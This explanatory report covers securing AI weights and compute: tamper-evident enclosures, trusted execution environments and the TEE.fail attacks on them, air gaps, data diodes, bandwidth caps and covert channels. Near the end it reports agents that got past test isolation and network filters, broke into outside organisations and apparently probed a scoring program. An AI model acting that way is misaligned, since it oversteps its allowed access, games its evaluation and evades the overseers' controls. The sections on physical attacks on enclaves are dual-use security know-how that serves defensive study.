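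*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, considers boundaries that rival states could check. It describes one highly speculative idea, a small data centre sealed in a shipping container. Inspectors would examine the container first, and its owner could then move it to a secret location as long as it kept sending evidence that nobody had opened it. If contact were lost for longer than an agreed time, the owner could be required to bring it back for inspection.

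However, a missed "all OK" signal is poor evidence of tampering because AI chips fail so often, as Harack and colleagues note. In a cluster that fails as often as Meta's did, staff who investigated every missed signal would spend most of their time on broken hardware, and an attacker could hide a tampered chip among the failed ones. Harack and colleagues would therefore add independent sources of evidence, such as cameras and power measurements, and perhaps have an inspector watch every repair. They leave open how much this supervision would slow the work.

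### How many devices an inspector has to check

Tamper-evident enclosures are useful only if somebody looks at them, and at a large site nobody can look at them all closely. Suppose that someone has altered a fraction f of the devices and an inspector picks n at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − f of being an unaltered device, so the chance that all n are unaltered is (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one altered device is therefore

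1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of devices have been altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. The size of the site hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work about as well among 100,000 accelerators as among 20,000.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 per cent of devices are altered. If only one in a thousand is altered, the same 300 checks have a 26 per cent chance of finding one, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks for a 95 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne observe that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal data, but thousands or millions to escape a limit on the use of accelerators. Sampling is thus a reasonable way to enforce a rule about large-scale computing, but it is nearly worthless against the theft of weights, because a sample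 is unlikely to include a single compromised device.

The formula also assumes that the inspector recognises every altered device. If the inspector misses half of the alterations, the 95 per cent falls to 78 per cent. O'Gara and colleagues warn that on-site inspections can only be so thorough, and an inspector who checks the seal without opening the box depends entirely on its quality.

Finally, the sample must be random and drawn from all the devices. Petrie and Aarne note that a company could report a few altered accelerators as "lost". The inspector can protect the result by choosing serial numbers from a complete list on the day of the inspection and counting any device the company cannot produce as a failed check.

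### What false alarms would cost

Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of triggering its tamper response by mistake. The site would then have about 100 false triggers a year. If the response permanently disables the accelerator, the site loses about 100 accelerators a year. If the response only erases keys, the site loses some working time while staff confirm that nobody has tampered with the device and load new keys.

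The losses look bearable at that rate, but the 0.1 per cent is only an illustration. Petrie and Aarne guess that protection which adds 1 or 2 per cent to costs would ordinarily be acceptable, and here the site would lose 0.1 per cent of its accelerators a year. For a training run the size of Llama 3's, the same rate would have added two or three interruptions to the 466. At 1 per cent, the site would lose about 1,000 accelerators a year, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that even a low rate could cause meaningful trouble across thousands of chips.

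The calculation also assumes that each false trigger disables one accelerator. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 and had the same 0.1 per cent rate of false triggers, the expected loss would still be about 100 accelerators a year, but each false trigger would disable 72 at once. A larger enclosure with more sensors and more openings might well have a higher rate.

The average of 100 a year holds whether or not the triggers are independent, but the worst year will be worse if many happen together. A cooling failure heats thousands of enclosures at once, and a sensor that reacts to rapid heating cannot distinguish this from an attack with a heat gun. If the response is permanent, an outage that would otherwise have lasted an afternoon could destroy much of the site. A saboteur who reached the cooling plant could cause the same failure. Erasing keys therefore seems the better defence against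 theft. Permanent destruction makes sense mainly where the owner is the suspected attacker, as under a treaty.

### Missing tests on AI hardware

Nobody appears to have published a prototype from 2025 or 2026 of a tamper-responsive enclosure around a data-centre accelerator, or a test of one. The false-alarm rate is therefore unknown, and the cooling arrangements described above are design ideas. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had extensively tested existing anti-tamper methods on the high-performance chips used for AI training. Most earlier research concerned low-power devices such as smart cards. The researchers suggested starting with reconfigurable chips as stand-ins if AI accelerator designers would not cooperate.

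Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption and is not an enclosure. They list the tamper-evident enclosure as future work, starting with existing seals, locks and cameras. They estimate that adapting these would take 2 to 10 person-years and that deployment would be possible in one to three years. They want an outside team to try to break the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) likewise recommends early research on seals and cameras for accelerators already in use. Petrie and Aarne give tamper-resistant hardware a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect their model weights.

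The draft SL5 standard, published almost a year after their report, does not specify a mechanism. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose one based on its own risk assessment, and mention erasing sensitive data as a possible response to tampering. They also note that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats their security features are meant to resist.

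## Encrypted computing and its weakness to physical access

An enclosure keeps tools away from a chip but doesn't stop an administrator who logs in to the machine. Encrypting the disk doesn't either, because the weights have to be readable while the model runs. To address this, chipmakers designed the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and whoever controls it. Data are decrypted only inside the TEE, and the processor computes on them in that form. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted data exist, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they are not yet mature enough for AI inference at scale.

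### One request, step by step

Take the earlier example of a company that licenses its model to a bank, which runs it on its own machines. This time the company sends only encrypted weights and keeps the decryption key on a server of its own, the key service. Under the design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, an AI security company, the bank's server would answer a question as follows:

1. The server starts a small program, the loader, inside the TEE. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the loader and of the software that booted the machine. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anybody alters the program.
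2. The hardware signs the fingerprints with a secret key. This signed statement is the attestation. It includes a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the loader can read.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the loader that the company approved.
4. If they match, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key and sends it to the loader.
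5. The loader fetches the encrypted weights and decrypts them inside the TEE.
6. The user's computer also checks an attestation, then encrypts the question so that only the TEE can read it. The loader runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

The server runs the first five steps at startup and repeats only the sixth for each question. The bank's other software relays all this traffic in encrypted form.

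The arrangement depends on the signing key in the hardware staying secret. Anyone who obtained that key could sign a false attestation for any software, and the key service would then send them the key that decrypts the weights.

Even a genuine attestation shows only which program is running, and that program could still leak the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to read the loader's source code and independently build an identical copy from it, so that nobody can secretly change the program between the source and the finished version. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes another gap. Many data centres manage their programs with Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a protected machine that has passed attestation. The paper's remedy is to release keys only to an application that has passed a separate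 check, and to disable the functions that copy out its memory.

The key service also gives the company some control over restarts. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. A bank that had stopped the model would then need the company's cooperation to start it again. The company could not use the key service to stop a loader that already had the key, but the bank could turn the server off. TEEs protect secrecy and integrity, but Schambach and colleagues note that whoever controls the infrastructure can easily deny service.

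### From the CPU to the GPU

TEEs began in central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a server's operating system. Intel's SGX isolates a single program, while its TDX isolates a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. AMD's SEV-SNP also isolates virtual machines. Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

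Nvidia has published little about how its version of encrypted computing works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design from patents and by intercepting messages between the system's components. They found that the system cannot operate without a CPU's trusted execution environment (TEE). The protected virtual machine on the CPU holds the data first and configures the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

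The two chips agree on a shared secret when they start, and derive from it the keys that encrypt traffic between them. The GPU decrypts what it receives and computes on readable data in its own memory. It also has an identity key, burned in during manufacture, and produces its own attestation. Schambach and colleagues describe how software in the virtual machine checks this attestation. The software sends the GPU a random number that must appear in the reply, so that nobody can reuse an old reply. It then compares the reported fingerprints with reference values from Nvidia.

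An attacker at the machine could try to read the data in four places:

- The CPU's memory consists of separate modules plugged into the circuit board. The data in them are encrypted, but anyone who opens the server can reach the connections.
- The link between CPU and GPU is just as easy to reach, and the session keys protect the data on it.
- The GPU's memory holds readable data but is in the same package as the chip. Gu and colleagues say that probing it would mean opening the package, with a high chance of destroying the silicon.
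- The links between GPUs carry data whenever a model is too large for one of them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of these links out of their design, and Gu and colleagues could not test a protected group of GPUs because their server did not support one.

The protection also slows inference. Schambach and colleagues ran a small model (8 billion weights) on one Nvidia H200 with and without it. The time between output tokens rose by 74 per cent when the GPU handled one request at a time, and by 35 per cent when it handled 64 at once. With a 35 per cent increase, a service would need about a third more GPUs for the same output. The test covered only one GPU, and larger models may behave differently.

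### TEE.fail and its predecessors

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with access to the inside of a server could defeat these protections. They placed a device between the server's processor and a module of DDR5, the current type of server memory, and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their equipment, which used parts from second-hand marketplaces, cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the server's owner already has.

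The attack exploits a trade-off in the design of server TEEs. Intel's earlier memory encryption, for personal computers, produced different encrypted text each time it encrypted the same data, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. To protect up to a terabyte, Intel adopted a method that produces the same encrypted text whenever the same data is written to the same place in memory. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats, which was enough for Chuang and colleagues to work out secret keys.

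Researchers extracted a key used in Intel's attestations from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false SGX and TDX attestations for software running without any protection. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, despite a feature AMD had added against earlier attacks of this type.

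The researchers got past Nvidia's protection by forging the attestation of the Intel CPU and presenting a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run AI workloads, including an interface to a language model, that passed Nvidia's check without any TEE protection. A user of such a service would have believed that nobody else could read the conversation.

Two attacks on the older DDR4 memory had become public only weeks before. WireTap came from the same two universities as TEE.fail, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Intel summarises both, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* compares them with TEE.fail:

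| Attack | Memory | Protections affected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Secret keys, by observing memory traffic |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | The ability to read and change protected memory |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's GPU protection through the CPU | Secret keys, by observing memory traffic, and with them false attestations |

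TEE.fail matters most for AI because it works on current servers, whose TDX and SEV-SNP protections Nvidia's GPUs rely on. Chuang and colleagues do not report stealing a model's weights, but in the earlier WireTap work the same team did something close to stealing a key from a key service. According to the online post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they joined a blockchain project's test network with a forged attestation, and the network sent them its central secret. A key service that accepted a forged attestation would release the key to a model's weights in the same way, and the thief could then decrypt the file. According to the post, WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15.

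### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three affected processor families (fourth-generation Xeon Scalable, fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6) but does not change the company's position. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update to the processor's built-in code can repair the memory encryption in current chips, so they expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* also rules out a fix for a physical attack on SEV-SNP that several members of the Battering RAM team reported. Intel does, however, offer partial protection against Battering RAM on its newer Xeons through an optional mode that checks memory integrity.

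The reply is fair about the documentation, since Intel had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. But many customers bought TEEs so that they would not have to trust whoever held the machine. SecurityWeek describes the technology as protection even against malicious insiders, who may well be able to open a server. The news article *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* attributes part of the problem to exaggerated promises and misconceptions among companies that use TEEs.

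Vendors sometimes fix faults they consider out of scope. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed another attack that requires physical access and could let an attacker run his own code on the small processor that manages SEV-SNP. AMD called this outside its threat model too, but had been releasing fixes since November 2025, probably because new firmware could solve the problem, whereas TEE.fail exploits the encryption circuits themselves.

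Research from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google found that a malicious cloud host could infer sensitive data without opening the server, from patterns in how a protected virtual machine uses memory. In its response, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on how to write the software inside the TEE.

### Why the location of the machine matters

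An attestation from a machine in an adversary's hands proves little, because the adversary may have extracted the key that signed it. The same attestation from a guarded building is much better evidence, since an attacker would first have to get a device past the guards and into a server. But the attestation usually doesn't include the machine's location. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an employee of a company that builds on TEEs, gives Google's cloud as an example. Google publishes the firmware for its protected virtual machines, so somebody who ran it on an Intel server in a basement would get an attestation that looked exactly like one from Google's data centre.

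An attacker can also impersonate the machines in a building without breaking into it. Chuang and colleagues say that one extracted key can sign false attestations on any CPU. The attacker can therefore buy a server of the right type, extract its key at home and send a forged attestation to a key service anywhere in the world. A service that accepts every genuine Intel processor is only as secure as the least protected of those processors.

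The obvious defence is for the company to list the identity of each processor in its own guarded building and refuse keys to all others, so that an attacker has to reach one of the listed machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such lists, or checks that a machine is in a trusted cloud. Intel has proposed a standard version, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The post describes it as promising, but the tools for it had not yet shipped.

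Microsoft's Azure cloud already adds its own signature to attestations, but according to the post, outsiders cannot confirm that the software running there matches Microsoft's published source code. Amazon's Nitro system is simpler to verify, but it does not encrypt memory and would not protect a customer from an Amazon insider with physical access. With all three clouds, the customer has to trust the operator.

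How much that trust is worth depends on the operator. A developer that runs its model in its own guarded data centre can use TEEs to keep remote attackers and most administrators away from the weights, and rely on escorts and locked doors for the rest. An insider who got 15 minutes alone with a server would still be a danger. The bank in the example is a harder case, because it owns the machines and controls their software. The company's encrypted weights are reasonably safe from outsiders who break into the bank's network, but much less safe from the bank itself, since $1,000 of equipment is trivial next to a model that cost hundreds of millions to train. The same applies to a government that hosts accelerators under a treaty and wants to evade the treaty's limits.

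### What the SL5 draft asks of future accelerators

Thiergart and colleagues want to remove the CPU from the chain of trust. Under their draft SL5 standard, an accelerator in a weight enclave would be its own security domain, and even someone with full control of the host server could not override the accelerator's rules. The host would pass along encrypted data that only the accelerator could decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a similar option, in which the host serves only as a router.

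The draft asks for four main functions beyond tamper protection:

- An identity key, set during manufacture, and a separate store for secret keys that the host cannot read. Accelerators use these to authenticate one another before exchanging data.
- Control over memory. The accelerator shuts the host out before it decrypts anything, and lets it back in only after encrypting the results.
- Encryption on every link between accelerators, which would cover the connections that the confidential inference design leaves out.
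- A signature check on all firmware and on every program the accelerator runs.

Thiergart and colleagues say that Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, still depends on a CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code, so a successful attack on the CPU also threatens the GPU. They add that current accelerators lack a defence against what they call composition attacks, in which a hostile host arranges individually approved operations in an order that leaks data. Signature checks cannot detect these attacks because each operation has a valid signature.

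The draft mentions two possible remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, excludes the CPU from the trusted components and has the accelerator's firmware verify the order of tasks. The other is to merge many small operations into larger programs and check in advance that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. A developer could do this without the chipmaker's help, but it would make the software more complicated.

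Moving trust into the accelerator would probably have blocked TEE.fail's route to Nvidia's protection, because the secrets would no longer pass through memory modules that anyone can reach by opening the server. An attacker would have to get inside the accelerator's package, which is much harder. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has tested it on a finished product. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, and whether checks on the order of tasks can work for training and for research into a model's inner workings.

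The signature rule would also slow down anyone investigating a fault. The draft bans interactive programming inside a weight enclave and requires all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. An engineer who suspected a model was misbehaving could still cut the power, but she could not first run an improvised diagnostic program on the weights.

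## Air gaps and limits on outbound data

Encrypted computing depends on chips that an attacker with physical access may be able to defeat. A developer can also control how data can leave the building. The strictest method is an air gap, which leaves no physical or automated connection between a system and outside networks. A less strict method keeps a connection but makes it too slow to carry the model's weights out in any useful time.

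### What counts as an air gap

NIST's glossary and Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (2007) define an air gap in the same way. Two systems have an air gap between them if they are "not connected physically" and any logical connection is not automated, so that "data is transferred through the interface only manually, under human control". Synac's *air gap* gives the example of a person carrying a disk across a room from one computer to the other.

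This wording does not mention radio. Josefowitz's *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (2022) records that members of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body that sets rules for website certificates, discussed adding "or wirelessly" to it. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* requires that the computer be unable to connect by cable or wirelessly. The draft SL5 standard bans wireless devices from its protected rooms and requires staff to remove or disable the wireless functions of all other equipment.

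People often call a system isolated when software merely restricts its connections. The main arrangements differ in what stays connected:

| Arrangement | Connection to the outside | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | The machine may be online; software limits what one program can reach | A flaw or a wrong setting in that software |
| Private cloud | A network that serves one organisation | Stolen credentials or a flaw in the access controls |
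| Firewall | A link that carries only permitted traffic | A flaw, a wrong rule, or a way to misuse permitted traffic |
| Data diode | A link that carries data in one direction | Something harmful or valuable to send in that direction |
| Air gap | None | A person or an object that crosses it |

An air gap can protect the customer or the developer. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, recommends air-gapped AI to defence organisations, research laboratories and operators of critical infrastructure, so that no cloud provider sees their questions. This protects the customer's data, and it also means the developer cannot access that copy of the model. The designs below instead protect the developer's weights.

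### The SL5 draft's network within a network

Thiergart and colleagues describe an isolated network, the SL5 Network, for developing and training models and using them inside the company. A public chat service would have to run outside it. The network contains the weight enclaves, which are inner zones for every system that works directly on the weights.

Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants to test a change to a model in a distant data centre. Under the draft, her work would go through these steps:

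1. She writes the code at a terminal in a protected room. The terminal has no route to the internet, and any outside data she uses has already passed through the separate staging area.
2. The code travels to the data centre over an encrypted link. At each end are at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic.
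3. Before the code enters the weight enclave, the company tests and signs it.
4. The accelerators in the enclave run the code on the weights. Software there can discard whatever the researcher does not need, such as the model's intermediate reasoning.
5. The remaining results leave through a connection whose hardware limits how many bits can pass each second.

Experiments that a model writes for itself run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that the strongest model could send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models would carry out. This reduces outbound traffic and keeps untested code away from the weights.

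The enclaves are called air-gapped, but the term is used loosely. NIST's definition requires manual transfer, whereas code enters and results leave these enclaves through a managed interface, apparently without anyone carrying them. They are better described as isolated zones with a narrow exit. The boundary of the whole SL5 Network is closer to a true air gap, since the draft prohibits all external connections.

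Each enclave has to be in a single building, and the draft forbids direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer too large for the capped connection goes on encrypted disks. Cables that carry an enclave's traffic outside the protected rooms run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the data are encrypted.

The draft leaves several choices open, including whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. More fundamentally, it is unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state, even with several encryption devices. The draft also has no settled plan for backups for encryption devices that fail closed, meaning they block all traffic when they break. This keeps the data secret but also blocks any stop command sent from another site.

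### One-way links and RAND's inference sites

A data diode carries data in one direction only. In a common type, an optical fibre has a light source only at the sending end and a detector at the receiving end, so the receiver cannot send anything back over it. Reversing a diode requires altering the hardware, whereas someone could make a firewall allow return traffic by changing its settings or exploiting a flaw in its software.

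A data diode lets data travel in only one direction, so the receiver can't acknowledge messages. The sender therefore has to repeat them or add extra data that the receiver can use to repair errors. The receiver must also check a message's signature before processing it, because the diode doesn't stop harmful data travelling in the permitted direction.

RAND combines diodes with two other protections in its August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, which would run finished models at SL5. It divides the site into partitions, so that a break-in at one does not open the rest, and connects them through formally verified protocols. In a simplified version, a question would pass through such a site like this:

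1. An outer partition receives the question and checks its format.
2. A diode carries it to the inner partition, which holds the weights.
3. The model produces an answer.
4. A separate diode carries the answer to an exit partition, which checks its format and length before releasing it.

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design obeys a stated rule for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tried. An engineer might prove, for instance, that the exit partition never releases a message above a certain length. The proof is useful only if the rule is well chosen and the physical circuit matches the design. RAND therefore follows the design from the first concept down to the circuit and leaves out every feature the site does not need, because a small system is much easier to verify.

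Diodes cannot prevent all theft from such a site. The site has to send out answers, and an attacker who controlled the inner partition could hide fragments of the weights in them, even if each message had the right format and length. The site therefore also needs to limit the total amount of data it sends out.

A stop command could enter through the inward diode, but confirmation that the model had stopped would have to come back through the outward one. An operator who cut the outward link first, to prevent a theft, could not check remotely whether the command had worked. She would need someone on site or an independent measurement, such as the building's power use.

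The stated aims of RAND's design are confidentiality and integrity. It puts less emphasis on availability, as does the similar concept by Comer and Young. Users who already accept interruptions should lose little when somebody stops the site in an emergency. But RAND also recommends the design for emergency response, where an interruption could be dangerous.

### How long it takes to carry the weights out

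The time to move a file is its size divided by the transfer rate. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, a thief needs 8 × 10^12 ÷ 10^6 = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days:

| Outbound rate | Time to send one trillion one-byte parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 kilobit per second | About 250 years |
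| 5 kilobits per second | About 51 years |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days |
| 16 megabits per second | About 6 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2.2 hours |

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices the theft. They leave each organisation to set the rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They note that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. Organisations where this is untrue need other controls.

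This may well be untrue for a large service. A service that produces a million tokens a second and sends each one as two bytes needs 16 megabits per second just for its answers. A connection of that capacity could carry the weights out in just under six days. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, that is enough for only 20,000 answers at a time. Sending 200,000 at a time would require 160 megabits per second, enough to carry the weights out in about 14 hours.

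A company's internal users are much easier to serve under a cap. A thousand researchers receiving 50 tokens a second each need 0.8 megabits per second in total. At that rate, sending out the weights would take about 116 days. An outbound cap is therefore a strong defence for a model used internally, but a rather weak one if the same model runs a popular product. A company can also lower the cap by sending out less of the model's output. If nine-tenths of the tokens are intermediate reasoning that users never see, discarding them before they leave lets the company cut the cap to a tenth.

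The six-day figure assumes that the thief uses the entire connection, which would interrupt the service and reveal the theft. A more careful thief might use one per cent of it and need about 19 months, by which time a newer model might have made the stolen one less valuable. But the operator still has to notice the stolen data leaving, and it might be disguised as ordinary answers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore add traffic accounting and searches for hidden messages.

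The calculation can also overestimate how long a theft would take. A thief who first reduced each parameter to half a byte, at some loss of quality, would halve the time. The time also depends on the combined limit for all copies of the weights. If ten sites each hold a copy and have a limit of 1 megabit per second, an attacker inside all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in just over nine days.

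A cap on outbound data protects only large files. At 1 megabit per second, sending out a cryptographic key or a document explaining how to train the model still takes only seconds. A cap also does not stop a rival from training an imitation on the model's answers.

### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic has used outbound limits since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level of its safety scale. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft.

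The company lists the limits among more than 100 security controls and calls them relatively unusual and experimental. It expected the rates to fall over time until a thief who had already broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed. In May 2025 it had not reached that point, and it gave no figure for the rate. But to set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, and this had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

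Anthropic did not intend these protections to cover attacks by states that specifically target it, or by insiders with access to systems that process weights. It presented the limits as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which it wrote might eventually be necessary. The SL5 draft is more demanding because its cap must hold even if nobody detects the attack. Anthropic was protecting a model that it sold to the public, so it probably had much less room to reduce its traffic than the draft assumes for internal use.

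### What crosses an air gap

An air-gapped site still has to bring in data, software, spare parts and people. Nevo's list of known ways to attack AI systems includes digital access to air-gapped networks, planted portable devices, compromised suppliers, and bribed or threatened staff. All of these use something that has to cross the gap or someone who is allowed to cross it.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that came to light in 2010 and sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. According to Computer Hope's *Air gap*, it infected an air-gapped system through a USB stick connected to a computer on the system's network. Stuxnet could operate without further outside instructions, so the attackers did not need a permanent connection.

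Stuxnet suggests that air gaps protect AI better against theft than against sabotage. A thief has to move terabytes out, while a saboteur only has to move one small program, altered update or batch of poisoned data inward, the direction in which supplies already travel. A cap on outbound data widens this difference because it slows theft but does not affect sabotage.

Caps on network traffic don't limit data carried on disks. The model in the example fits on a single one-terabyte drive, and a courier who takes a day to deliver it moves data at an average of 93 megabits per second, far above any strict cap. The SL5 draft relies on such deliveries between enclaves. Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk as long as the thief cannot get the key, so the disk and key should travel separately, under different people's control. An employee who could copy unencrypted weights to a disk could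 bypass the cap.

Data can also leave an isolated machine through a covert channel, a route that nobody intended for communication, such as the heat or radio waves a computer gives off. Software already running on the machine varies the signal, and a nearby receiver decodes it. *BitWhisper* (2015), by Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, used heat to pass at most 8 bits an hour between neighbouring computers. At that rate, sending a trillion one-byte parameters would take over 100 million years. Guri's *RAMBO* (2024) used radio waves from a computer's memory and reached about 1,000 bits per second, which would cut the time to about 250 years.

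MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors should tolerate low leakage rates at sites whose owners might cheat on an agreement, because this makes the defences far cheaper and quicker to install. In its example, a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take more than three years to leak at 5 kilobits per second.

The argument is convincing for weights, provided that the channels can't be combined. If a thousand servers each leaked 1,000 bits per second and receivers could tell them apart, the total would be 1 megabit per second, which would bring the time to leak the trillion-parameter model back to 93 days. The argument doesn't apply to cryptographic keys, so the site still needs shielding for those.

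### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

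The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably carried it out until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later paused other work, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses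 internet curbs* (2026).

The agents in the Hugging Face case were in a test environment that was supposed to isolate them, Anthropic's evaluations had the wrong settings, and OpenAI's September run relied on a network filter. In each case the agents reached outside computers without anybody carrying data across, which means an automated route to the outside must have existed. None of these environments was an air gap in NIST's sense, so the incidents are poor evidence that a model could escape from a site with no outside connection.

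The summer's incidents are better evidence that developers can be wrong about how isolated a system is. Staff could make the same mistake about an air-gapped network if a technician connected a maintenance cable or left a wireless card switched on. NIST's catalogue therefore calls for organisations to test regularly whether they can get data out. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes the same requirement but doesn't set an interval. Given the summer's incidents, a fixed interval and testers from outside the company seem sensible.

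An outbound cap would probably have done little to prevent the break-ins. A connection limited to 1 megabit per second can still send more than 10 gigabytes a day, which is more than enough for commands and small programs. Such a cap slows a model's attempt to copy itself out, but a model that can reach outside computers can do harm with far less data. To prevent that, the developer has to remove the connection or restrict which messages it can carry.

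### The cost to updates, research and training

Ordinary servers download security updates automatically. Behind an air gap, someone has to get each update, check it, carry it in and install it, so known flaws stay unpatched for longer. Attackers on the internet cannot reach those flaws directly, but an insider or a program that has already crossed the gap can. RAND's fixed software reduces the number of updates needed.

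Researchers lose more, because their work depends on new papers, datasets and software libraries from outside. Under the SL5 draft, all of these have to wait in the staging area. If a company has too few people to review everything the screening flags, the draft lets it review only a sample. A company that brings in a lot of outside data will therefore tend to have either long queues or weaker checks.

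The draft tries to limit the damage by applying its strictest rules only to the weight enclaves. In the rest of the SL5 Network, staff and models can try out code that has not passed full human review. Nevo similarly proposes capped and vetted interfaces for much of the work, and air-gapped access for work that gives people the most freedom with sensitive material. Both approaches depend on how much research can be done without direct access to the weights, which studies of a model's inner workings clearly need.

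Limits on outbound data hinder training across several sites the most. In the usual method, each group of accelerators holds a copy of the model, works on different data, and exchanges corrections to the weights with the other groups after every step. If a trillion-parameter model exchanges one byte per parameter every ten seconds, each site has to send 800 gigabits per second, which is 800,000 times a cap of 1 megabit per second.

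Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rules. They mention a speculative alternative, which is to use reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores, and have couriers carry the corrections between sites once a day. At ten seconds a step, the usual method makes 8,640 exchanges a day, so each site would have to work almost independently between deliveries. Reinforcement learning may tolerate this better than other training because much of its computing goes into attempting the tasks. The draft cites no test of the idea at scale.

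If no better method appears, a developer that follows the draft will have to fit each large training run into one building. This would make a run easier to halt, because the operator would have only one site to shut down, but it would also give a saboteur a single target.

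## Controls built into chips that can stop them working

Encryption and isolated networks help keep the weights from outsiders, but whoever owns the accelerators still decides what they run. In the earlier example, a company that licensed its model to a bank could not stop the bank's copy without the bank's help. A hardware-enabled mechanism could change that. It is a function in or around a chip that reports on or restricts the chip's use, even after the seller has delivered it.

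Governments want controls built into chips because export rules and treaties apply to machines in other countries. Existing laws rely mostly on developers' own reports. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), but no independent device confirms the count. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working and found that those a treaty would need most were the furthest from working.

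### Location checks

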